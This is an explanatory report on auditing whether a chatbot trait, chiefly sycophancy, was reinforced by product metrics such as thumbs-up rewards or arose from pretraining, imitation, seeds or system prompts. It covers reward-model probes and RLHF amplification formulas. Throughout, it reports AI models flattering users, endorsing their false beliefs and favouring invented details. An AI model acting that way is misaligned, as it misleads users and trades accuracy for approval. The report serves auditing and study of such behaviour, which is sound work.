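# How to show whether an AI model's behavior was reinforced by product metrics or arose by accident

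## How product metrics can shape a chatbot's behavior

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots with similar abilities can behave quite differently. For example, one flatters users, another ends every reply with a question, and some overuse a particular phrase. In this report, a trait is any such measurable tendency in a model's outputs. The trait with the most public evidence is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgment.

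Companies that run chatbots also track product metrics, which measure how people respond to the chatbot. Examples are the share of replies that earn a thumbs-up, the number of users who come back the next day, and the time they spend. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. People sometimes respond well to a chatbot's habit that does them no good, and a company that uses their responses to shape its model can strengthen the habit without meaning to. The same habit can also arise for reasons unrelated to any metric. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how a company makes a chatbot.

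### From raw text to a finished chatbot

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts its parameters, the numerical weights inside it, to reduce its error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had to filter out such replies when they tested base models for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

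In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models, and trains the model to imitate those responses.

The next stage, preference training, uses preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person or another model preferred. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. He adds that the preferred answer need not be correct, since it only has to seem better than the alternative shown.

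Developers often use these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Suppose that for a prompt *x* a person chose response *y_c* and rejected *y_r*. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and training reduces this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the person prefers *y_c*. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. So the reward model lowers its loss by scoring whichever response people chose further above the other. The formula doesn't measure whether a response is true, so if raters tend to prefer flattering answers, the reward model will learn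 to score flattery higher.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Any score used this way is a reward signal, and a company usually combines several. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its signals are meant to measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals affect how the chatbot behaves. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

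These later stages take much less computation than pretraining. According to figures that Türkoğlu (2026) collected in *Large Language Models*, pretraining the early model GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. For InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Yet raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. A little training at the end can greatly change a model's manner, which is one reason people tend to suspect the last stages first when a chatbot behaves oddly.

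During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues published their checkpoints and the data for every training stage. Companies with commercial chatbots generally keep both private.

A company training a chatbot usually produces several candidate versions, for example by adjusting the data or a reward weight, and tests them before deciding which one to launch. It starts with offline tests, which need no public users. These include fixed sets of questions, safety checks, and long sessions in which staff talk to the model and form an impression. Promising candidates go on to an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to different versions and compares how the users behave. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the versions.

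### Three places where a metric can enter

Product metrics shape a chatbot's behavior most directly when they are used as a reward in training. Suppose users of a cooking assistant give a thumbs-up to 4 percent of its plain replies and to 6 percent of replies that open by praising the cook's idea. The company trains a reward model to predict thumbs-up and uses its predictions in reinforcement learning. After thousands of updates, the assistant praises a plan to leave raw chicken on the counter overnight. In practice, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used heart reactions as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

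A metric can also filter the data that a company reuses for training. For example, the maker of a language-tutoring chatbot might save only conversations longer than twenty minutes as examples for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. If long conversations contain more replies that end in a question, the next version would ask more questions. It would learn this by imitating conversations selected for their length, even though nobody scored the questions. The trait would already be present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so an investigator who looked only at the reward would miss its origin.

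Finally, a company can use the metric to decide which candidate model to launch. Say it has five candidates, and one addresses users by their first names far more often than the rest. In a week-long A/B test, slightly more of that candidate's users come back, so the company launches it. Because the metric played no part in training, it could only help select a trait that training had already produced. The company also used it for just one choice, whereas a reward signal is applied many thousands of times during training. Such choices can still add up over many releases, especially if conversations with each launched model are used to train its successor.

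All three routes appear in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the process behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict several kinds of user behavior, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether a reply would get a thumbs-up. These predictors worked badly as direct rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the thumbs-up predictor came to favor flattery. Meta therefore did not use the predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning, but it used two of them to help rank responses for reuse as training examples. It also A/B tested every model update for engagement, typically giving the new and old versions 10 percent of traffic each.

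So user signals were still in the pipeline after they were taken out of the reward. The main reward at Meta came from paid annotators, and the company asked them to rank responses by how engaging they were. A reward can therefore encourage engagement without using any metrics from real users, and a search for product metrics in the training code would not reveal this.

### Where else a trait can come from

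A habit that pleases users may have another source altogether. There are at least seven to consider.

A model may have inherited a trait such as flattery from its pretraining text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of example responses and measured 32 cognitive biases in the results, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared their fine-tuning data. Flattery is not a cognitive bias, however, and the result may not carry over to every trait.

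A chatbot may also have learned the behavior by imitating example responses. If the people or models who wrote the examples were effusive, the chatbot will be too. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. On every test, each model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Pretraining and imitation together therefore account for most of the sycophancy in these models.

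Models also imitate earlier turns in a conversation. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They think the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. That is probably right, but the reward model could still have given higher scores to a chirpy tone, and emojis may come with that tone.

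Behavior can also transfer, meaning that what a model learned under one condition appears under conditions where nobody rewarded it. For example, a company might train a model to be warm in a companionship feature and find that it is also warm when answering tax questions. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the more strongly a model takes on a persona in the area of its training, the more the persona shows elsewhere. The relationship is close to a straight line once the rates are suitably rescaled, and models from the Qwen and Llama families fell on roughly the same line.

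Chance can also affect a model's behavior. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. If a company compares one old version with one new version and finds a gap of that size, the seed alone might explain it.

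A chatbot's trait may come from its system prompt rather than the trained model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation, and a line such as "be warm and encouraging" can change every reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that updates to its chat service's system prompt had largely dealt with some weaknesses in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It left fixing the models themselves to later releases.

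Sometimes the cause is a software fault. A program might insert the wrong system prompt or load one batch of examples ten times. Someone who sees only the chatbot's replies might well blame the effects of a fault on engagement metrics. For example, Meta's characters sometimes fell into loops and produced replies that ran past the length limit. Part of the fix was to change how the training calculation treated the marker that ends a turn.

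### The auditor's question

An auditor here is anyone who has to determine where a trait came from, whether inside the company or for a regulator or a court. Roughly, the auditor needs to find out whether the trait would be as common if the company had not used the metric at any of the three points. The answer can be a matter of degree, because a trait can have more than one origin. For example, a model may inherit a mild tendency to agree with people, and a thumbs-up reward may then double it. An auditor who finds the tendency in the base model therefore can't rule out the metric as a contributing cause. Thumbs-up data somewhere in the pipeline is also weak evidence that the metric contributed, since the trait might have been just as common without that data.

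Knowing what caused a trait matters first for fixing it. If the system prompt caused it, a company can fix it by editing the prompt, which can take only an hour. If training caused it, a new prompt may hide the trait without removing it. In April 2025, OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit the damage and then restored the previous version of the model. A repair aimed at the wrong stage can also fail, as the emoji experiment showed. Yang and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, arguing that work on preference training alone may not be enough if most of the sycophancy is present by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

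A trait's origin also affects whether it will come back. A quirk that arose by chance will probably disappear when the company retrains with a new seed. A trait inherited from the base model is likely to reappear in every chatbot built on that model. If a product metric reinforced the trait and the company keeps using that metric, each new candidate will be pushed toward the trait again, and even a model that starts without it may develop it.

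Developers decide that a thumbs-up should count as a reward, how heavily to weigh it against accuracy, and whether a candidate with better return rates should go out to everyone. Yang and colleagues therefore draw a slightly too sharp contrast in responsibility when they argue that blaming preference training shifts attention from what developers decide to what users like, whereas tracing a trait to the training examples directs attention to the people who chose them. The trait's origin does change which decision the auditor has to examine and whose records to request: those of the team that chose the training data, the team that set the reward weights, or the managers who read the A/B test and approved the launch.

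## What it means for a trait to be selected for

Suppose an auditor concludes that thumbs-up data made a chatbot more flattering. Readers could take this to mean that flattery became more common as training raised the thumbs-up score, that training spread flattery because flattery raised the score, or that someone at the company wanted a flattering chatbot. The second claim implies the first, but the first can be true without the second. The third is independent of the other two and needs its own evidence.

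### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have terms for the first two claims. Sober (1984), in *The Nature of Selection*, distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* a trait and illustrated the difference with a child's toy. Hodges' Model (2017), a blog, quotes a description of the toy from an essay that Sober also published in 1984. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size are also the same color, and the smallest are black. The toy therefore selects the black balls, but they reach the bottom because they are small. A small pink ball would also have fallen through, and a large black one would have stuck.

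*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines both selection for a trait and selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms with it do better on average than those without it, for whatever reason. For a chatbot, the reward or product metric takes the place of survival and reproduction. Selection for flattery means that adding flattery to a response raises its reward. Selection of flattery means only that flattering responses tend to earn more reward, perhaps because of something else about them. Flattery is a by-product if it spreads without itself raising the reward or the metric.

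Some traits always occur together. Every animal with a heart, for example, both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that in such cases there can't be natural selection for one trait and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that this is an ordinary question about causes, which experiments can answer. The question is how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently, or thumped without pumping. Geneticists who find two genes that always occur together can disable one, then the other, then both. An auditor with access to a reward model can run this kind of test more easily. She can write a warm reply that doesn't flatter and a cold one that does, even if the chatbot never produces either, and compare their scores.

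The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010) raises a more practical objection. It argues that the distinction depends on the observer, since every physical difference makes some causal difference, and that nobody can tell which traits mattered without nearly complete information. The first claim seems too strong, because a ball's color makes no difference to whether it fits through a hole. The second is a reasonable concern for anyone who sees only a chatbot's replies, but it applies much less to the company, which can run its reward model on any text it likes.

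A trait can also be selected for without becoming more common. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses a laboratory study of the water boatman, an aquatic insect. When males competed for mates, a large segment on the front legs hurt a male's chances. But males with large segments also tended to have large bodies, which helped, and the two effects canceled out. Similarly, a chatbot's rate of flattery might stay flat because a thumbs-up signal pushed it up while an accuracy signal pushed it down. An auditor would then be wrong to infer that the thumbs-up signal didn't reward flattery. If the company later gave the accuracy signal less weight, flattery would increase.

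### Why a plausible purpose is not enough

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticized biologists for explaining every feature of an organism by what it is good for. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St. Mark's in Venice. Mounting a dome on rounded arches always creates these spaces, whether or not there is anything to put in them. The mosaics at St. Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists similarly confused a feature's current use with the reason it arose, and that they accepted explanations merely because they were plausible.

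Gould and Lewontin discuss an experiment on bluebirds. A researcher put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning male was aggressive toward the dummy and his mate the first time, and much less so later. The researcher explained this aggression as a guard against cuckoldry, which serves no purpose once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the male might have recognized the dummy from the first trial. Showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid would test this. Another team repeated the study on a related species and found no aggression by males toward their mates. They then devised a new evolutionary story that covered both results.

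People reason about chatbots in the same way. They argue that flattery brings users back and returning users are good for business, so the company must have trained its chatbot to flatter. This may well be true in a given case, but the argument would sound just as plausible if the chatbot had picked up flattery from its pretraining text. Flattery's current effect on users doesn't show how it arose. An auditor needs a test that could show the explanation is wrong, such as measuring flattery in a checkpoint from before the metric had any influence.

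Gould and Lewontin also warned against dividing an organism into traits too casually. The human chin results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, though it looks like something that evolved for a purpose. Flattery might be similar, because a reward model may respond to a general enthusiasm that includes praise, exclamation marks and warmth. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which of them it rewards. An auditor should try several ways of defining the trait before deciding that a particular trait is the cause.

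Flattery can be selected for without anyone wanting it. Natural selection has no intentions, and users' thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery while everyone at the company dislikes it. Conversely, a manager who wants a flattering chatbot might get one by editing the system prompt, which involves no reward. Evidence of intent therefore comes mostly from what people wrote and said, and much less from the reward. Evolving Thoughts rightly points out that the whole church of St. Mark's exists to display such decoration. Likewise, a company that tunes everything for engagement does have a purpose, even if flattery was no part of it.

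### How far a reward moves a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much a given reward changes a trait under ideal training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a base policy, written π_base(*y* | *x*), which is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* before this stage of training. Training then looks for a new policy π that earns a high reward *r* without straying too far from the base policy:

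$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward reward, with larger values meaning a harder push. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

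Training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows with its reward. Dividing by the normalizer *Z*, the average weight, makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if response A earns one point more than response B, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of about 2.72.

Now let *g* be a trait, equal to 1 if a response shows it and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* after training is the base policy's average of *g* times the weight, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves a covariance:

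$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

So the trait becomes more common exactly when the base policy's responses that have it get higher weights, on average, than those that don't. The Price equation in evolutionary biology has the same form, with reproductive success in place of the weight.

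A covariance measures how two things vary together, whatever the cause. The theorem therefore describes selection of a trait, not selection for it. It predicts the same rise in flattery whether flattery caused the reward or merely accompanied something that did.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, there is a simpler version. Let *p* be the share of base responses with the trait, *m*₁ the average weight of those responses, and *m*₀ the average weight of the rest. Then

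$$\text{change in the trait's share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt. Before training, 20 percent of the model's responses agree with the user and 80 percent correct the mistake. Agreement gets a reward of 1 and correction gets 0. With β = 1, the weights are *m*₁ = *e* ≈ 2.72 and *m*₀ = 1, so *Z* = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 1.34. Agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.205, from 20 to about 40 percent. If training is twice as strong, with β = 2, agreement reaches 65 percent.

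The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model agrees half the time. If the model never agrees, or always does, the reward changes nothing. In this idealized setting, a reward can amplify a trait but can't create it. Even so, an auditor's tests of an early checkpoint could easily miss a habit that appears in one response per thousand. With the same one-point advantage and β = 5, training would bring that habit to about 13 percent of responses.

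### A trait that rises without earning anything

Now suppose that a warm response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, whether or not it flatters. A third of the base policy's responses are warm. Flattery appears in 40 percent of the warm responses and 10 percent of the others, which makes 20 percent overall.

With β = 1, *Z* is 1/3 × 2.72 + 2/3 × 1 ≈ 1.57, and the share of warm responses rises from 33 to about 58 percent. Flattery has no effect on the reward, so it is still present in 40 percent of warm responses and 10 percent of the rest. But because many more responses are now warm, the overall rate of flattery rises by about a third, to 0.576 × 0.40 + 0.424 × 0.10, or about 27 percent.

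If the reward had gone only to flattery, warmth would have risen as the by-product. Both traits go up either way:

| Share of responses | Before training | Only warmth earns reward | Only flattery earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Flattering | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| Flattering, among warm responses | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Flattering, among other responses | 10% | 10% | 23% |

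An auditor can't tell from the first two rows alone which trait was rewarded. The last two rows show it, because a reward for flattery increases flattery both among warm responses and among the others. Biologists make the same kind of comparison with regression, estimating the effect of one trait while holding others fixed. Jeler notes that this estimate can differ sharply from the trait's overall association with success.

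The comparison works only if the auditor thought to measure warmth. If the reward favored long answers, and long answers contained more flattery at every level of warmth, flattery would rise in both of the last two rows even though flattery itself did not increase the reward. Changing one feature of a response and rescoring it is more reliable than sorting the responses a model produces.

A metric can still cause a by-product. In the warmth example, flattery would have stayed at 20 percent without the reward for warmth. If the company introduced that reward because warm replies got more thumbs-ups, the metric did make the chatbot more flattering. Whether flattery is a by-product or was selected for affects how to fix it. If it is a by-product, the company could keep rewarding warmth and break the link between the two, for example by adding training examples that are warm and candid. If flattery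 were as rare in warm responses as in the others, rewarding warmth would no longer increase it. If flattery itself is rewarded, breaking its link with warmth would leave that reward in place.

### Picking the best of several

Developers can also use a reward to choose among finished responses. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Meta did something similar when it ranked responses for reuse as training examples. Shapira and colleagues found that the change in a trait is again a covariance:

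$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here *U* is a response's rank, the fraction of base responses whose reward is no higher. A response is chosen if the other *N* − 1 all rank lower, which has probability *U* to the power *N* − 1. The formula assumes no ties, so in the examples above the program must break ties at random. When agreement is rewarded, best-of-four returns an agreeing response unless all four responses are corrections, which has probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Agreement therefore rises from 20 to 59 percent. When only warmth is rewarded, 80 percent of the chosen responses are warm, and flattery rises to 34 percent as a by-product.

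A launch decision resembles best-of-*N* sampling, with whole models in place of responses. But a company makes that choice only once, from a handful of candidates, and releases the winner with all its traits. If a model wins because it responds faster, users also get its flattery, its frequent use of first names, and any quirks caused by its random seed. A flattering candidate's win in a single A/B test is therefore weak evidence of selection for flattery.

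### Where the formulas stop

The theorem describes perfect training, which real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from limited data and that real training may not reach the best policy. Their derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a trait rewarded on some prompts can transfer to others.

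Even within the theory, an auditor who knows only the average rewards could get wrong whether training makes a trait more or less common. When training is weak, a trait becomes more common if responses that have it get a higher reward on average. When training is strong, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose agreeing responses always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and one in ten gets 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β = 0.2, its share of responses rises from 20 to 21 percent. With β = 1, its share falls from 20 to 4 percent, because training moves most of the probability to the few corrections that get 5.

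### What an auditor has to establish

To show that a product metric reinforced a trait, in the sense of selection for the trait, an auditor has to establish four things.

1. **The metric entered training or a launch decision.** It may have served as a reward, as a filter on training data, or as a test that candidates had to pass. A number that managers merely watched on a dashboard doesn't count.

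2. **The metric favored the trait itself.** The auditor has to check this at the place where the metric entered, which means the reward model's scores in one case and the results of an A/B test in another. It isn't enough that people usually preferred agreeing responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few agreeing responses that lose very badly can still pull the average reward for agreement below that for correction. When they tested public reward models, agreement came out ahead on a sizable minority of prompts. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake in it. A thumbs-up normally comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so if they are right, it is an especially risky reward.

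3. **The trait rose under that pressure.** The auditor needs measurements from before and after the metric took effect, on the same prompts. The case is stronger if giving the metric more weight produces more of the trait. If the trait didn't rise, the auditor should check whether another reward was holding it down before dropping the matter.

4. **Rival origins don't explain the rise.** New example responses, a changed system prompt, a software fault or a different random seed could each raise flattery in the same release. So could a reward for some other trait that flattery accompanies. The most direct check is to repeat the training without the metric, several times with different seeds, and see whether the trait rises anyway. Usually only the company can do that.

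## Testing whether the reward favors the trait

An auditor with access to a company's reward model can test whether it favors a trait. On one view, this is the best evidence of where the trait came from, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the reward scores highly. A finished chatbot's habits mix the effects of pretraining, imitation and reward, whereas the scores show what one stage of training was pushing toward. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, argue in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that even subtle preferences matter because they decide which response scores higher when two good qualities conflict, such as a confident answer and an honest admission of doubt.

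The basic test is a reward probe, which changes one feature of a response and measures how the reward changes. The hard part is changing only that feature.

### Why average rewards mislead

An auditor can be misled by comparing the average rewards of flattering and non-flattering replies without changing any of them. This method is easier, since it only requires labeling a few thousand replies, but Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain its flaw in *RATE*. Suppose the negative movie reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos but doesn't respond to sentiment will still give the positive reviews a higher average reward, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it rewards positive sentiment. Flattering replies may likewise be longer, warmer or better formatted than the rest.

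A gap in average rewards is evidence of selection of flattery. To show selection for flattery, the auditor needs a different quantity:

$$\text{effect of the trait} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward, *x* is a prompt, and *y*(1) and *y*(0) are otherwise identical responses with and without the trait. Real data almost never contain both versions, so someone has to write the missing one.

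### Rewriting twice

A language model can produce thousands of rewrites cheaply, but it tends to change more than it was asked to. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change nothing except the trait. Comparing an original with its rewrite would then measure the trait and the corrections together. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting twice:

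1. Take a response and record whether it has the trait.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to reverse the trait and leave everything else alone.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to restore the trait's original state.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the reward of the one without the trait from the reward of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.

Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so both have had their typos corrected. Write Re(*y*, 1) for a rewrite that gives response *y* the trait and Re(*y*, 0) for one that removes it. The estimate from response *i* is

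$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the trait} \\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ lacks it} \end{cases}$$

and the average of all the δ's estimates the trait's effect on the reward.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a trait that should not affect the reward, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews began with "It" and scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites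 correctly shows no effect.

Suppose the trait is worth τ points and the rewriter's corrections are worth *c* points. Single rewriting then gives τ − *c* for responses that have the trait and τ + *c* for those that lack it. The errors cancel if the two groups are the same size and have typos at the same rate, but not if one group has more typos, and an auditor usually can't know about every such imbalance. In the vowel experiment, the estimates from average rewards and from single rewriting both fell further below zero as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

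In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that classifies the sentiment of reviews, since a review's length should barely affect its output. They made long reviews in the sample more and more likely to be positive. Comparing averages wrongly showed a large effect of length. Single rewriting did much better, but its estimate drifted downward as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger. The estimate from double rewriting again stayed stable.

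For real reward models, too, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. One reward model had been built partly to fix an earlier model's preference for long answers, and by the double-rewrite estimate it improved less than the averages suggested. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that it corrects typos just as often when adding the trait as when removing it. The second is that the side effects change the reward by the same amount whether or not the trait is present, so that a typo lowers the reward as much in a flattering reply as in a plain one.

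The first assumption is harder to defend for flattery, because adding praise usually makes a reply longer and removing it makes the reply shorter, so the changes in length do not cancel. An auditor could check whether length matters by adding a neutral sentence, as long as the praise, to the version without praise. If the reward rises as much as it does with praise, the reward model was responding to length.

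Adding a trait can also affect the reward differently from removing it. An early checkpoint that rarely flatters produces mostly plain replies, so the effect of adding flattery to plain replies is most relevant to how the habit could have spread. Reporting only the overall average may hide this difference. An auditor should also use many responses and more than one rewriter, since *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes carefully chosen rewordings that keep the meaning of two responses but reverse which one the reward model prefers.

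### How often the reward favors agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues measured rewards on questions with known answers. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64. They scored all the responses with public reward models.

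These reward models usually favored the correction, but on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, they gave a higher average reward to responses that agreed with the mistake, which is often enough to matter. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether this tilt predicts behavior. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement and applied best-of-*N* selection to a different model's responses. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The tilt was measured on responses that one model wrote to order, yet it correctly predicted what would happen with another model's ordinary responses. This makes the result informative, even though choosing by a reward is expected to favor what the reward favors.

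They also found that a model tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than it was before that stage, even though the reward favored correction on most prompts. This can happen because a count of prompts ignores the size of each gap in reward, and because training on some prompts can change behavior on others. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude from a figure below 50 percent that the reward was harmless.

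These measurements compare average rewards, so they have the weakness that Reber and colleagues describe. The agreeing responses might have been shorter or more confident than the corrections. Rewriting the responses doesn't fully solve the problem here, because a response that stops agreeing with a false belief also becomes more accurate. Keeping the responses fixed and changing the prompt is a cleaner test.

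Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The auditor uses the reward model to score the answers "Canberra" and "Sydney", then scores both again after the user adds, "I think it's Sydney." If Canberra leads by three points at first and by one point afterward, the user's stated belief shifted the scores two points toward the wrong answer. The right answer still scores higher, so an auditor who only counted the prompts where the agreeing answer scores higher would miss this shift. The auditor should compare the leads rather than the raw scores, because training a reward model determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

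### Finding rewarded habits without naming them first

A probe tests only the traits that an auditor thinks of. Several methods from 2026 search for traits the auditor hasn't considered. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) describe one in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model reads sampled replies with their rewards and proposes features that seem to go with high rewards. Other models rewrite replies to add or remove each feature, and the reward model scores the results. The program keeps the features that raise the reward but that a separate AI judge rates unfavorably, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

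Wang and colleagues applied this method to a leading public reward model from Skywork. The search produced 17 candidates across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts with three different rewriters. One was putting three spaces between words, which the search found by accident after a typo in a sampled reply led it to try other typographical oddities. Another was telling users who asked for support for a conspiracy theory that their vigilance showed responsible skepticism. In a follow-up test where users asked about made-up events, replies with invented details scored 2.5 points higher on average, although the AI judge preferred them in only 16 percent of comparisons.

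The effect of a trait on the reward also varied with the topic. Formatting a reply as a list made almost no difference over a broad mix of prompts, but it added 2.3 points when users asked how to do an everyday task. An auditor who tests for flattery only on factual questions could therefore miss a reward for it in conversations about business plans or poems.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses, one of which scored higher, and state which habits explain the difference. A second model then adds the proposed habit to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the reward rises for the originally lower-scoring response and falls for the other. He and colleagues used explanations that passed to train the first model further.

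Requiring the reward to rise when a habit is added and fall when it is removed gives some protection against the side effects of rewriting. If the rewriter's corrections always raise the reward, any habit will pass the first test but fail the second. On one public reward model, 48 percent of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o, which had no such training, and 21 percent for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of features. Because more than half of the best explainer's proposals failed, an auditor should treat them as leads to test.

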